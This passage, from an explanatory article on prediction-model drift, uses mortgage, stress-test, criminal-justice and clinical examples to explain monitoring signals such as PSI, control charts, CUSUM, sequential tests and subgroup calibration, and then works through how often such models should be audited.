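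Retraining would have helped, though less than the study's figures imply. When the researchers refitted the model with every earlier year of loans, its error fell from 14.7 to 8.3 points for 2005 and from 25.5 to 15.1 points for 2006. Even when they also gave it the actual path of house prices, about half the error remained. But the refitted model for 2006 used the two-year outcomes of loans made in 2005, which were not complete until the end of 2007. A lender in January 2006 had complete outcomes only for loans made up to the end of 2003. The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, four months after the prices of top-rated subprime securities had begun to collapse.

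### Mortgage models after the crisis

If securitisation were the whole explanation, mortgage models should have become reliable once investors stopped buying subprime loans. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested this in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, a working paper from the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), using millions of ordinary and high-risk mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. They trained a model on each year's loans and tested each model on the loans from all 13 years, which gave 169 results. As before, a loan counted as a default if it got into serious trouble within two years.

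A model trained on loans from 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults among home purchase loans made in 2007, and 52% too few among loans that refinanced an existing mortgage. These are O/E ratios of about 1.6 and 2.1 after one year. A model trained on 2007 loans predicted 47% too many defaults for 2006 purchase loans and 113% too many for 2006 refinance loans. Kiefer and Mayock also describe a 2012 study by An and colleagues, in which a model of subprime loans made in 2003 underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by roughly 40%.

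In calmer years the errors were much smaller. The model trained on purchase loans from 2012 predicted 5% too many defaults for 2013 and 20% too few for 2016. A four-year-old model could therefore be more accurate than a one-year-old model used after the economy had changed. The grid also contains large errors for models trained on one post-crisis year and tested on another. Investors bought hardly any privately securitised loans in those years, so securitisation cannot be the only cause.

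Kiefer and Mayock next gave the models the actual later changes in house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment, which no lender could have known. The underprediction for 2007 shrank from 37% to 12% for purchase loans and from 52% to 32% for refinancing, so even perfect economic forecasts would not have eliminated it.

One reason is that the predictors changed in importance. Among purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with a credit score above 800 were 36 percentage points less likely to default than otherwise similar borrowers below 550. For 2016 the difference was 4.8 points. Kiefer and Mayock treat this as instability, but the overall default rate also fell, from 11.8% to 1.8%. Relative to that rate, the credit score mattered about as much in 2016 as in 2007, which fits FICO's claim about ranking. The loan-to-value ratio became less important even relative to the default rate. The extra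 risk from borrowing almost the full price of the house, compared with less than 60% of it, fell about twentyfold, from 17.6 points to 0.9, while the default rate fell by a factor of about 6.5. A small deposit is dangerous mainly when house prices fall, because the owner may then owe more than the house would sell for.

The paper also reports that random forests usually predicted the number of defaults less accurately than regression. This is weak evidence about machine learning in general, because the two methods counted defaults differently. The forests labelled each loan as a default or not, using a cut-off tuned on loans from 2004, whereas the regressions added up probabilities. A cut-off that gives the right total in 2004 may give an inaccurate one in 2007, even if the forest still ranks loans well by risk.

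### A stress test that nobody refitted

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the US government created to support housing finance, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages in mid-2008. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, ran a quarterly stress test to check that each company could survive ten years of bad conditions, and both passed comfortably. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

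*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015), a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta working paper, reconstructed the part of a regulator's stress test that predicted defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The regulator estimated the model's parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997. It never re-estimated them or added a variable while the test was in force, although lending practices were visibly changing. Frame and colleagues suggest that transparency may have been one reason. The law required the regulator to disclose the model in full, and it published every equation and parameter in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so any important change would have been administratively cumbersome.

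To measure how much of the failure came from the model itself, they gave it the actual path of house prices and interest rates. It still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5% at the end of 2007, when the true rate was about 2%. In 2008 the true rate rose to 2.5%, but the prediction barely changed. The model's errors had been fairly small between 2002 and 2006, so an auditor extrapolating from those years would have had no reason to expect an O/E ratio of 4 or 5.

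Refitting the same equation every quarter on the latest seven years of data cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Much of the improvement came from the loan-to-value ratio, as in the FDIC study. In data from before 2000, loans for more than 90% of a house's value were about four times as likely to default as loans for less than 60%. By the end of 2008, the refitted model estimated that they were 16 times as likely to default.

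The refitted model could adapt quickly because it predicted defaults quarter by quarter, so refitting didn't require waiting two years for each group of loans. But Frame and colleagues recorded a default only once a foreclosure was complete, then dated it back to the last payment. If the refitting used those earlier dates, it relied on some information that a regulator would not yet have had.

The next table shows when each version of the model would have projected losses above the 0.45% minimum capital that the law required for such guarantees, and the loss it projected when the government took over. All three versions use the regulator's house-price scenario.

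| Version of the model | Projected loss first exceeds the minimum | Projected loss at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Original, never refitted | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with credit scores, documentation and local economic data | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

Refitting the default model would have produced the warning three quarters earlier, and using better predictors would have gained another two. An even earlier warning also required a harsher scenario. In the regulator's scenario, house prices rose slightly for ten quarters and eventually fell 11%, but they actually fell 18%. With the actual price path and the fullest model, the test would have shown the shortfall in late 2006. The test also ignored future lending, and more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.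 An audit of the default model alone would have missed both the mild scenario and the omission of future lending.

### Scores in criminal justice

Courts, prisons and parole boards use risk scores to predict outcomes such as a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction. Montana, Nagin, Neil and Sampson (2023) studied what they call cohort bias, using the records of Chicago children born in different years. They trained models on the older cohorts to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger cohorts. The models overpredicted arrest within every racial group, and with every model type and set of predictors the researchers tried.

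The study can't show that the younger cohorts behaved better, because changes in policing over the same years could also have lowered their arrest rates. Whatever the cause, the old models overstate the chance of arrest. The outcome for this kind of prediction also isn't complete until a person turns 25, so even a new model used on 17-year-olds has been trained on people born at least eight years earlier.

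Static-99R, a ten-item scale for men convicted of sexual offences, has degraded in a similar way to the FICO score. The scale ranks men by risk, and separate tables, called norms, convert each score into an expected rate of reoffending. Around 2009, the original Static-99's developers found that men in newer samples reoffended less often than the first tables implied, although the ranking still worked. They issued new tables and have revised them since. An evaluator who scores a man correctly but uses an old table can overstate his risk.

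Bail reform could make pretrial scores outdated much more suddenly. Koepke and Robinson argued in 2018 that scores built from records that predate a reform produce "zombie predictions". If a court starts to send text-message reminders or help with transport, more defendants will turn up, but the score will still be based on years without that help. Koepke and Robinson's argument explains how a score could fail, but it isn't a measurement of how much any particular score has drifted. Missing outcomes make drift hard to measure, as they do in lending. A defendant detained until trial can't miss a court date, so if a judge detains someone because of a score that is too high, the mistake won't appear in the records.

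### Speed and delay compared

The harm drift can do before anyone notices depends on its speed and the label delay. The last column of this table multiplies each yearly rate by the time it takes to see a complete outcome.

| Model and period | Time to a complete outcome | Measured change per year | Change during that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE, 2001–2011 | About a month | Overprediction up 7% | Less than 1% |
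| Mortgage model trained on 2012 purchase loans, tested on 2013–2016 | Two years | O/E ratio up about 9% | About 20% |
| Subprime model, loans of 2001–2004 | Two years | O/E ratio up about 20% | About 43% |
| Subprime model, loans of 2004–2006 | Two years | O/E ratio up about 38% | About 89% |
| Chicago arrest models | Up to eight years | Overprediction in younger cohorts | Unknown |

In its calm years, the mortgage model drifted only slightly faster than EuroSCORE, but far more error could build up before its outcomes were complete. This delay matters even more for models that predict arrest. If such a model's overprediction grew by only 3% a year, it would reach 27% after eight years.

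The direction of the error also affects who has a reason to look for it. The mortgage models predicted too few defaults, so lenders and investors eventually lost money and had to find out why. When a criminal-justice score is too high, most of the harm falls on the people scored, through detention or closer supervision. The court that uses the score is harmed much less, so an outside auditor may be the first to have a reason to check it.

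## Choosing which signals to watch

A lender that waits a year to learn which loans default can monitor its model in the meantime. It can check within minutes whether an applicant's data arrived complete, and within a few weeks whether its applicants and their scores differ from those in the development data. These early signals can reveal a broken data feed or a new kind of customer long before the first default. But only outcomes show whether the predictions were right, so an auditor has to know which failures each early signal would miss.

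### Missing and late inputs

Operators should first track the share of inputs that were missing when the model ran, since Kopanitsa's live systems were worse calibrated in months with more gaps. The score alone doesn't show how much was missing. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed a model at Amsterdam University Medical Centers that predicts whether a blood culture will grow bacteria. It gives a probability as soon as it has 20% of the vital signs and 20% of the laboratory results it needs, and updates it every 20 minutes. Two patients can therefore have the same score even if one's record is nearly complete and the other's is mostly empty. The operator should store the inputs as the model received them, with their arrival times, because the finished record won't show what was missing when the model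 ran.

Counting missing values doesn't detect a value that is present but has changed in meaning. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a scorecard that treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the past two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file for marketing. Every applicant gains an enquiry, and some now look riskier although nothing about them has changed.

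### The population stability index

A check on how the inputs are distributed would pick up the extra enquiries. Lenders usually rely on the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input, such as income, into bins and compares the share of people in each bin at development, qⱼ, with the share now, Pⱼ:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here is an invented example with three income bins.

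| Income | Share at development (q) | Share now (P) | P − q | ln(P / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.405 | 0.0608 |
| Middle | 40% | 35% | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.0067 |
| High | 30% | 20% | −0.10 | −0.405 | 0.0405 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.108 |

The two factors in each row always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The example is just inside the range for a small change. Some firms use a single limit of 0.2, which Solozobov describes as a heuristic with no known error rate.

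Du Pisanie and colleagues report the criticism that these cut-offs ignore the sample size and the number of bins. With ten equal bins and only 100 new applicants, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.10 more than a third of the time. With 100,000 applicants, chance would add almost nothing, but a large and certain change could still fall below 0.10. If 10% of all applicants had moved from the high-income bin to the low one, the PSI would be 0.07. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty at either date.

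Replacing the cut-offs with a significance test creates the opposite problem, because in large samples the test flags trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the case of a scorecard built on 100,000 people, half of them men. If men make up 50.5% of the next 100,000, a standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although no lender would care about the difference. They suggest also reporting the overlap, which a manager can understand without a rule of thumb. It adds up the smaller of the old and new shares in each bin. In the income example it is 30 + 35 + 20, or 85%, so 15% of applicants would have to change bins to restore the old distribution.

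### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

A more basic limitation is that the PSI ignores how the model uses an input and what happens to the people being scored. *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk* (Forrest and Djurovic, 2025) demonstrates this with an invented portfolio of 3,300 borrowers. Two attributes divide the borrowers into six groups, and a logistic regression predicts their defaults. The table shows the results of applying that model, unchanged, to two later versions of the portfolio. The expected defaults, O/E ratios and AUROCs follow from the counts and weights in the paper.

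| | Development | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 3,300 | 8,318 | 3,354 |
| PSI across the six groups | | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| Expected defaults | 132 | 145 | 130 |
| Observed defaults | 132 | 145 | 175 |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

In the first shift, the lender gained about 5,000 borrowers of a low-risk type that the scorecard already handled well. The PSI was three times the threshold for a substantial change, but the predictions were as good as before. In the second shift, the mix of borrowers hardly changed, while defaults in one small group rose from 5 to 47. The PSI for each attribute, computed separately, was below 0.001. If the lender had followed the usual cut-offs, it would have rebuilt the scorecard after the harmless first shift but not after the damaging second one.

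Forrest and Djurovic chose an unbalanced and poorly specified scorecard, so real cases will seldom be this extreme, but the weakness is general. Solozobov added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 transactions and monitored it with a combination of signals that don't require outcomes. The signals detected the drift in every test in which the inputs changed, but in none in which only the link between inputs and fraud changed. A more sensitive detector wouldn't help, because the data it examines are the same before and after such a change. Fraudsters can exploit this by making new kinds of fraud resemble ordinary purchases.

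Input checks do better when the change is in the records themselves. In 2015 American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases, and the number of diagnosis codes grew from about 13,000 to 68,000. A PSI computed on the raw codes would have been infinite, since the old codes disappeared. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) first grouped the codes from both versions into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and then compared 239,246 admissions to one hospital between 2008 and 2019.

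Their method sorted the years into two clusters, 2008 to 2014 and 2015 to 2019, without using outcomes. They also trained a model on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested it on every year. The sensitivity of their random forests split the years at almost the same point, between 2013 and 2014. Models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch.

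The input check detected a change that affected accuracy, even after the grouping had removed much of the difference between the codes. This was a fairly easy test of early warning, because the hospital knew about the switch in advance. The significance tests treat the 12 years as independent, although the data contain only one big change, which affected both the inputs and the models. The database also disguises admission dates, so a record may carry the wrong year. The study therefore can't show that the warning would have come before the loss of accuracy.

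### Scores and outputs

A frozen model's scores can shift only if its inputs do. Tracking the scores filters out input changes that don't affect them. It also shows how many people are above the decision threshold, which determines the staff's workload. It cannot show whether the new scores are right. In the invented portfolio, each of the six groups has its own score, so the PSI of the scores equals the PSI of the groups and is misleading in both cases.

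The average score is a particularly weak signal. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that one attribute can raise predictions while another lowers them, so the average default risk can stay the same even though the borrowers are quite different. An operator should compare the whole distribution of scores.

Medical images show how far inputs and outputs can diverge. A neural network first reduces an X-ray to a long list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer turns that list into scores. If h is the representation, W the weights of the last layer and b a constant, the raw scores are

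z = Wh + b

If a matrix W maps a model's representation to its scores, any change δ in the representation for which Wδ = 0 leaves every score the same. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) made six such changes to the representations in two public chest X-ray classifiers. A monitor on the representation raised an alarm all six times, although no prediction had changed, while a monitor on the outputs did not.

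They then altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and lower contrast. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To see which signals tracked harm, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The shift in the average predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score worsened, but a signal taken from the representation was the best guide to losses of AUROC. The right signal therefore depends on which kind of accuracy matters to the users. Neither classifier had reached the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75, and artificial blur is only a rough substitute for a new scanner, so the rankings may not hold in a hospital.

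*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* supports the same conclusion, using 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 emerged. In a review of such work, Badea and colleagues note that monitors of images and outputs can react to a change that doesn't affect overall accuracy. Such an alarm is a reason to obtain outcomes for a sample of recent cases, but it isn't enough to justify retraining.

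### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some software estimates a model's current accuracy from the probabilities the model predicts. NannyML's method is called confidence-based performance estimation. If a model flags 1,000 patients and gives each a 10% risk, about 100 of them should have the outcome, so the estimated precision is 10%. Sensitivity and AUROC can be estimated with similar calculations.

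*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which uses the method to judge how well a program classifies objects in the sky, says the method assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that the relationship between inputs and outcome has not changed. Most of the drift in the clinical and credit studies violated one or both assumptions. In the clinic whose patients' risks had halved, the method would still have estimated a precision of 10% when the true precision was 5%. It would also have estimated an O/E ratio of exactly 1 every year, because it uses the predicted number of outcomes in place of the observed number.

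In the invented portfolio, the method would estimate an AUROC of 0.89 after the first shift, close to the true 0.87. After the second shift, it would estimate 0.86, well above the true 0.61. Solozobov warns that the estimates usually become too optimistic under concept drift, when the operator most needs them to be accurate.

The estimate can become more useful once outcomes arrive. It is the AUROC the model should have on the current mix of cases if its probabilities are still correct. If the observed AUROC and the estimate fall together, the cases have probably become harder to rank. A large gap between them, such as 0.86 versus 0.61, means the model's probabilities no longer fit the people it scores.

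### Control charts and cumulative sums

With outcomes available, an operator can plot accuracy directly. The difficulty is then to distinguish real change from ordinary variation between months. Factories have long used control charts for this purpose. A common version draws limits around the average monthly result:

limits = average ± 2.66 × average change from one month to the next

Chance alone would rarely produce a result outside the limits. Schinkel and colleagues used such charts on the Amsterdam blood-culture model for a year from October 2021. Doctors couldn't see the model's predictions, so it could not influence the outcomes. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 over 3,035 visits, with monthly values between 0.68 and 0.86. The AUROC and the Brier score stayed within their limits, but the share of patients admitted to hospital did not. That share fell while the hospital was relaxing its COVID-19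 rules. An operator who watched only the patients' characteristics would have raised an alarm about a model that seemed to be working normally.

However, the charts would probably have taken a long time to reveal a fairly serious decline, such as a steady loss of 0.05 in AUROC. An average month had about 34 positive cultures, so the monthly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, and limits three standard errors on either side of the mean run from about 0.63 to 0.93. The researchers also set their limits using the same 12 months they were checking. With limits based on earlier data, they could have detected a model that was already worse when the year began.

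The stable Brier score of 0.10 is a poor test of calibration, though they treat it as a sign that calibration was good. The rate of positive cultures was 13.4%, compared with 11.5% in the development data. If the model's average prediction had stayed at 11.5%, its O/E ratio would have been 1.17, but this error would have added only about 0.0004 to the Brier score. Giving every patient a risk of 13.4% would have scored 0.116. A chart of the O/E ratio would be a better check on calibration.

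A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding small, persistent errors because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. If Oₜ is the observed number of outcomes in month t and Eₜ the number the model expected, then

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Oₜ − Eₜ − k)

The operator raises an alarm when C exceeds a chosen limit. The allowance k, usually half of the increase worth detecting, stops small random excesses from building up. Suppose a model expects 30 deaths a month and the true average rises to 36. A control chart with limits at three standard deviations would raise an alarm only after a month with at least 47 deaths, which would take about two years to occur on average. A CUSUM with k = 3 and a limit of 22 would raise an alarm after about eight months. This CUSUM detects only underestimated risk, so the operator needs a second sum, with O and E exchanged, to detect overestimates.

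### Finding when a change began

After an alarm, the operator also has to know which of its past data still describe the present. Adaptive-window detectors estimate the date of the change. *One or two things we know about concept drift* explains the best-known one, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing). It keeps a record of the model's errors and, as new ones arrive, tries every possible date s at which to divide the record:

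d = max over s of | average error after s − average error before s |

The program scales each difference by the expected random variation. If the largest scaled difference is too big to be due to chance, the program takes the date that produced it as the estimated start of the change.

Davis (2019), in *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, developed a detector for clinical models that applies this idea to calibration, and Davis and colleagues published a version of it in 2020. It works in four steps:

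1. The detector keeps a calibration curve, which gives an estimated true risk for every predicted risk. When a patient's outcome arrives, it moves the curve slightly to fit the new result.
2. It records how far the model's prediction for that patient lies from the curve.
3. An adaptive window compares recent distances with older ones and raises an alarm if they have grown.
4. The cases since the estimated date of change become candidates for updating the model.

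Because the curve covers the whole range of risk, the detector can find errors that cancel out in an overall O/E ratio. The team's employer, Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), reports that the system was highly accurate in various tests on simulated data. Simulation is a natural first test because the researchers know exactly when the drift began, but it is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on live records, where outcomes arrive late and definitions change.

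The operator also has to decide how far each outcome should move the curve. Large steps make it fluctuate after a few unusual patients, and small steps make it slow to follow a real change. Because the detector responds to growing miscalibration, it may never raise an alarm about a model that was badly calibrated from the start. An auditor should therefore compare the curve with the ideal one as well as with earlier versions of itself.

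### Tests that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is valid for one look at the data. An operator who repeats it every week and stops at the first significant result will eventually get a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a data stream in which nothing changed. A standard test with a 10% false-alarm rate stayed within that rate when they ran the test once, but soon exceeded it when they recalculated the test as data came in.

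Their alternative needs a loss for each case, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. From the baseline data they calculate an upper bound U on the model's average loss. From the live data they calculate a lower bound Lₜ that is designed to hold at every moment at once, so checking it often does no harm. The operator also chooses a tolerance ε, the largest increase in loss that it is willing to ignore. The alarm sounds when

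Lₜ > U + ε

If the true loss never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level set in advance, such as 5%. In one simulation with 1,000 baseline cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm was therefore strong evidence that the error rate was more than 7.5 points above the measured baseline.

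Unlike the PSI, this test responds only to harm. When Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits, blurring the images or drawing zigzags across them did not consistently raise the error beyond the tolerance. Moving the digits did, although people would probably consider that the mildest change. The test can use outcomes that arrive late, but it can't detect harm before they arrive.

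One version of the test also allows for gradual drift, but it measures the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model works well for 24 months and its error rate then jumps by 10 points. The average since launch takes another 24 months to rise by 5 points, and the alarm can't reliably sound before then. To fix this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm. False alarms are then inevitable in the long run, though the operator can make them rare. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method and finds that the expected delay before an alarm is shorter for more harmful changes.

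If outcomes are expensive to collect but not delayed, an operator can combine a few real outcomes with many estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label the cases without real outcomes, then corrects for that model's mistakes. Suppose radiologists read 100 randomly chosen X-rays a month and the second model labels another 5,000. Judged by the second model's labels, the deployed model is wrong on 12% of the 5,000. On the 100, its error rate is 20% judged by the radiologists' readings but 14% judged by the second model's labels. The second model's labels understate the error rate there by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (20 − 14), or 18%.

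This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, although a bad one makes it noisier. That is an advantage over confidence-based estimates, which rely on assumptions an operator can't easily check. The method suits X-rays, which an expert can read today, better than loans, because nobody can know today who will default next year. A lender also can't use past defaults as its sample, because they are not a random selection of borrowers.

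### Why subgroups need their own figures

An overall figure can stay perfect while the model overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in another. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for all 1,000 patients, of whom 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B. The true risk then falls to 9% in group A and rises to 14% in group B. The hospital sees 72 outcomes in A and 28 in B, which add up to the 100 that the model predicted. The O/E ratio is 1.0 overall, 0.9 in group A and 1.4 in group B. EuroSCORE II had the same problem in Milan, with opposite errors for planned and emergency surgery.

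Separate figures for each group also help locate the problem when the overall figure is bad. After the second shift in Forrest and Djurovic's portfolio, the O/E ratio was 1.35. All of the excess came from one group of 142 borrowers. The scorecard predicted almost no defaults in this group, but 47 occurred. For everyone else, the ratio was 0.99. Even at the start, five of the 100 people in this group had defaulted, although the scorecard rated them its safest. A separate figure for the group could have prompted questions before the model was used.

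The AUROC also needs to be calculated separately for each patient group, because it combines how well a model ranks patients across groups with how well it ranks them within a group. A model can get a high AUROC by ranking old patients above young ones, even if it can't tell which of the old patients are in danger. A hospital that uses the score only on its geriatric ward needs the AUROC for that ward.

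The operator should choose the groups before looking at the results, since the worst of 50 groups will look bad by chance. Sensible candidates are legally protected groups and groups whose data reach the model in different ways, such as patients from different hospital sites or scanners. A small group may have only a few outcomes a month, so a monthly chart would show mostly noise, but a CUSUM can add up the outcomes over several years. The size of each group is also worth tracking, because it is known immediately and because growth in a group that the model has always served badly will reduce overall accuracy even if nothing else changes.

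Outcomes may also be missing more often for some groups than for others. If a court detains a larger share of one group before trial, its records on missed court dates cover a smaller share of that group, probably the people judges considered safest. Two groups can then have the same O/E ratio even though the score is much less accurate for one. An auditor should report the share of people with known outcomes alongside each subgroup result.

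## Deciding how often to audit

How long a model can safely go between audits depends on how fast its accuracy changes, how much error its users can tolerate, how long outcomes take to arrive, and how many outcomes there are. Hospitals have had little help in combining these factors. In 2022, Davis and colleagues noted that there was still no general guidance on how often to take measurements or how large a sample to use.

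### How much error is too much

The tolerated error should come from the decision that the model supports. In the invented clinic, treating the high-risk group at a predicted risk of 10% remains right until its true risk falls below the 8% threshold, when the model is overpredicting by 25%. A limit of 20% leaves some margin. If overprediction starts at zero and grows by a fraction g each year, then

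years until the limit = ln(1.2) / ln(1 + g)

At EuroSCORE's rate of 7% a year, this gives 2.7 years.

A lender can derive a similar limit for discrimination. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *How High Does Your Gini Need to Be?*, calculate the lowest Gini coefficient with which a lender can meet its own targets. Suppose a share p of all applicants would default, and the lender wants to approve a share A of them with a default rate of at most B. If good and bad applicants' scores have normal distributions with equal spread, the minimum is

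G = 2Φ( [Φ⁻¹(A(1 − B)/(1 − p)) − Φ⁻¹(AB/p)] / √2 ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With p at 10%, a lender that wants to approve 70% of applicants and keep defaults to 5% needs a Gini of 0.53. If its scorecard starts at 0.60 and loses 0.02 a year, it has three and a half years. The figure applies to all applicants, so a Gini measured only on accepted ones won't do.

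Tran and Nguyen also estimate the chance that a scorecard's true Gini exceeds the minimum for a given business target, allowing for sampling error. For a scorecard with a measured Gini of 0.602, the chance was 86% for a profit target with a minimum of 0.536, but only 15% for a lending target with a minimum of 0.666.

Some models need to be checked much sooner. Kopanitsa's Systems A and B had average calibration slopes of 0.88 and 0.86 over their first six months. If the slopes declined steadily, both fell below 0.85 between three and a half and five months after launch. A hospital with a limit of 0.85 would have needed to check at least every quarter, and an annual audit would have found the problem more than six months late.

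### How many outcomes an audit needs

An auditor also needs enough outcomes to distinguish drift from chance. When the outcome is rare, the standard error of ln(O/E) is about 1/√O, where O is the number of observed outcomes. For an 80% chance of detecting an error at the 5% significance level, the error has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power). If predicted and observed outcomes differ by a factor R, the required number is

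O = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)² = 7.84 / (ln R)²

For an error of 20%, R is 1.2 and the auditor needs about 236 outcomes. The table assumes that 4% of cases have the outcome.

| Error to detect | Outcomes needed | Cases needed | Hospital with 1,000 cases a year | Registry with 30,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 863 | 21,600 | 22 years | 9 months |
| 20% | 236 | 5,900 | 6 years | 10 weeks |
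| 50% | 48 | 1,200 | 14 months | 2 weeks |
| 100% | 16 | 400 | 5 months | 5 days |

The 236 is close to the number recommended by the statistician Steyerberg, who advises having more than 250 people with the outcome and 250 without it to detect small but important errors. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) reports his advice, and its simulations show that even 200 outcomes can give imprecise estimates of calibration.

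The calibration slope needs more data than the O/E ratio. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculated that, for the precision they wanted, a model predicting whether Covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital needed 149 outcomes for the AUROC, 182 for the O/E ratio and 408 for the slope. With a small sample, auditors can easily reject a good model or accept a bad one. In the paper's simulated samples of 100 patients, drawn from a population in which the model was perfectly calibrated, the estimated true risk for patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100%.

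The sample-size formula assumes that the error was 20% throughout the sample. When a model drifts, the early cases have smaller errors and bring down the average. If overprediction grew by 7% a year from launch, the small hospital, with its 40 outcomes a year, would need about five and a half years to have an 80% chance of noticing. By then the model would be predicting about 45% too many outcomes.

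### How much time is left after an audit

By the time an audit is complete, its result is already old. It describes the model at about the middle of the period from which the cases came, and the auditor then has to wait for the last outcomes. Let M be the measured ratio of predicted to observed outcomes, L the highest ratio that users can tolerate, d the label delay and w the length of the period that supplied the cases, both in years. Then

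time left = ln(L / M) / ln(1 + g) − d − w/2

The next audit should take place within this time. For a model that underpredicts, M and L are the inverse ratios. The table shows the result when an audit finds perfect calibration (M = 1) and the limit is 20%.

| Model | Yearly growth in error | Label delay | Period needed for 236 outcomes | Error built up by the audit date | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
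| Surgery score, large registry | 7% | 1 month | 10 weeks | 1% | 2.5 years |
| Surgery score, small hospital | 7% | 1 month | 6 years | 23% | None |
| Mortgage model, calm years | 9% | 2 years | 10 weeks | 20% | About a week |
| Subprime model, loans of 2001–2004 | 20% | 2 years | 10 weeks | 47% | None |

If the auditor waits for complete outcomes, no audit schedule can keep the subprime model within its limit. Auditing every month instead of every year wouldn't help, because each audit would still measure the model's performance on old loans. The lender has to shorten the delay, for instance by using the defaults in each loan's first six months. Audits could then be about five months apart, if there were enough early defaults to measure the model's performance.

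The yearly growth rate is an estimate, so a cautious auditor should use the high end of its plausible range. At 10% a year instead of 7%, the surgery score would reach its limit after 1.9 years instead of 2.7.

### Pooling outcomes across sites

The small hospital, by contrast, gets its outcomes quickly but has too few of them. Six such hospitals could together collect 236 outcomes in a year. Davis and colleagues suggest that small organisations might monitor models jointly through health information exchanges, the networks hospitals use to share records.

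Pooling works well when the cause of drift is national, such as safer surgery, but badly when it is local. If a faulty data feed makes the model overpredict by 20% at one of the six hospitals, the pooled overprediction is only about 3%. Opposite errors at two hospitals can cancel out. The hospitals must also run the same model, which excludes products that the vendor retrains at each site.

Davis and colleagues think that the right level for monitoring and adjusting a model depends on its purpose. A score that compares hospitals should be monitored and adjusted centrally, because it has to show how each hospital departs from the common standard. A model that guides the treatment of individual patients needs to be accurate locally.

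A compromise is to use a weighted average of each hospital's own result and the group's, as Rubin did with the law schools. If hospitals' true O/E ratios typically differ by about 20%, the result from a hospital with 40 outcomes should get about 60% of the weight. This makes the estimate less noisy but pulls it towards the average even when a hospital has an unusual problem, so local staff still need to watch for missing inputs and sudden changes in workload.

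### The price of looking often

Testing more often creates false alarms. If a model has not changed and its operator runs a separate test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

With five independent measures a month, it is 95%.

The operator could divide the 5% by 12 and require each monthly test to meet a level of 0.42%. Each test would then need about 410 outcomes, up from 236, to have the same chance of detecting a 20% error, but the registry has only about 100 a month. The operator might do better to keep the ordinary monthly test, which has a 45% chance of detecting such an error, and repeat any failed test on new outcomes before acting. A model that hasn't changed has only a 5% chance of failing again.

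For the small hospital, monthly significance tests are almost useless. With three or four outcomes a month, a test would flag a 20% error about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it would flag a perfect model. The hospital would learn more from a cumulative sum.

### The cheapest interval for sudden failures

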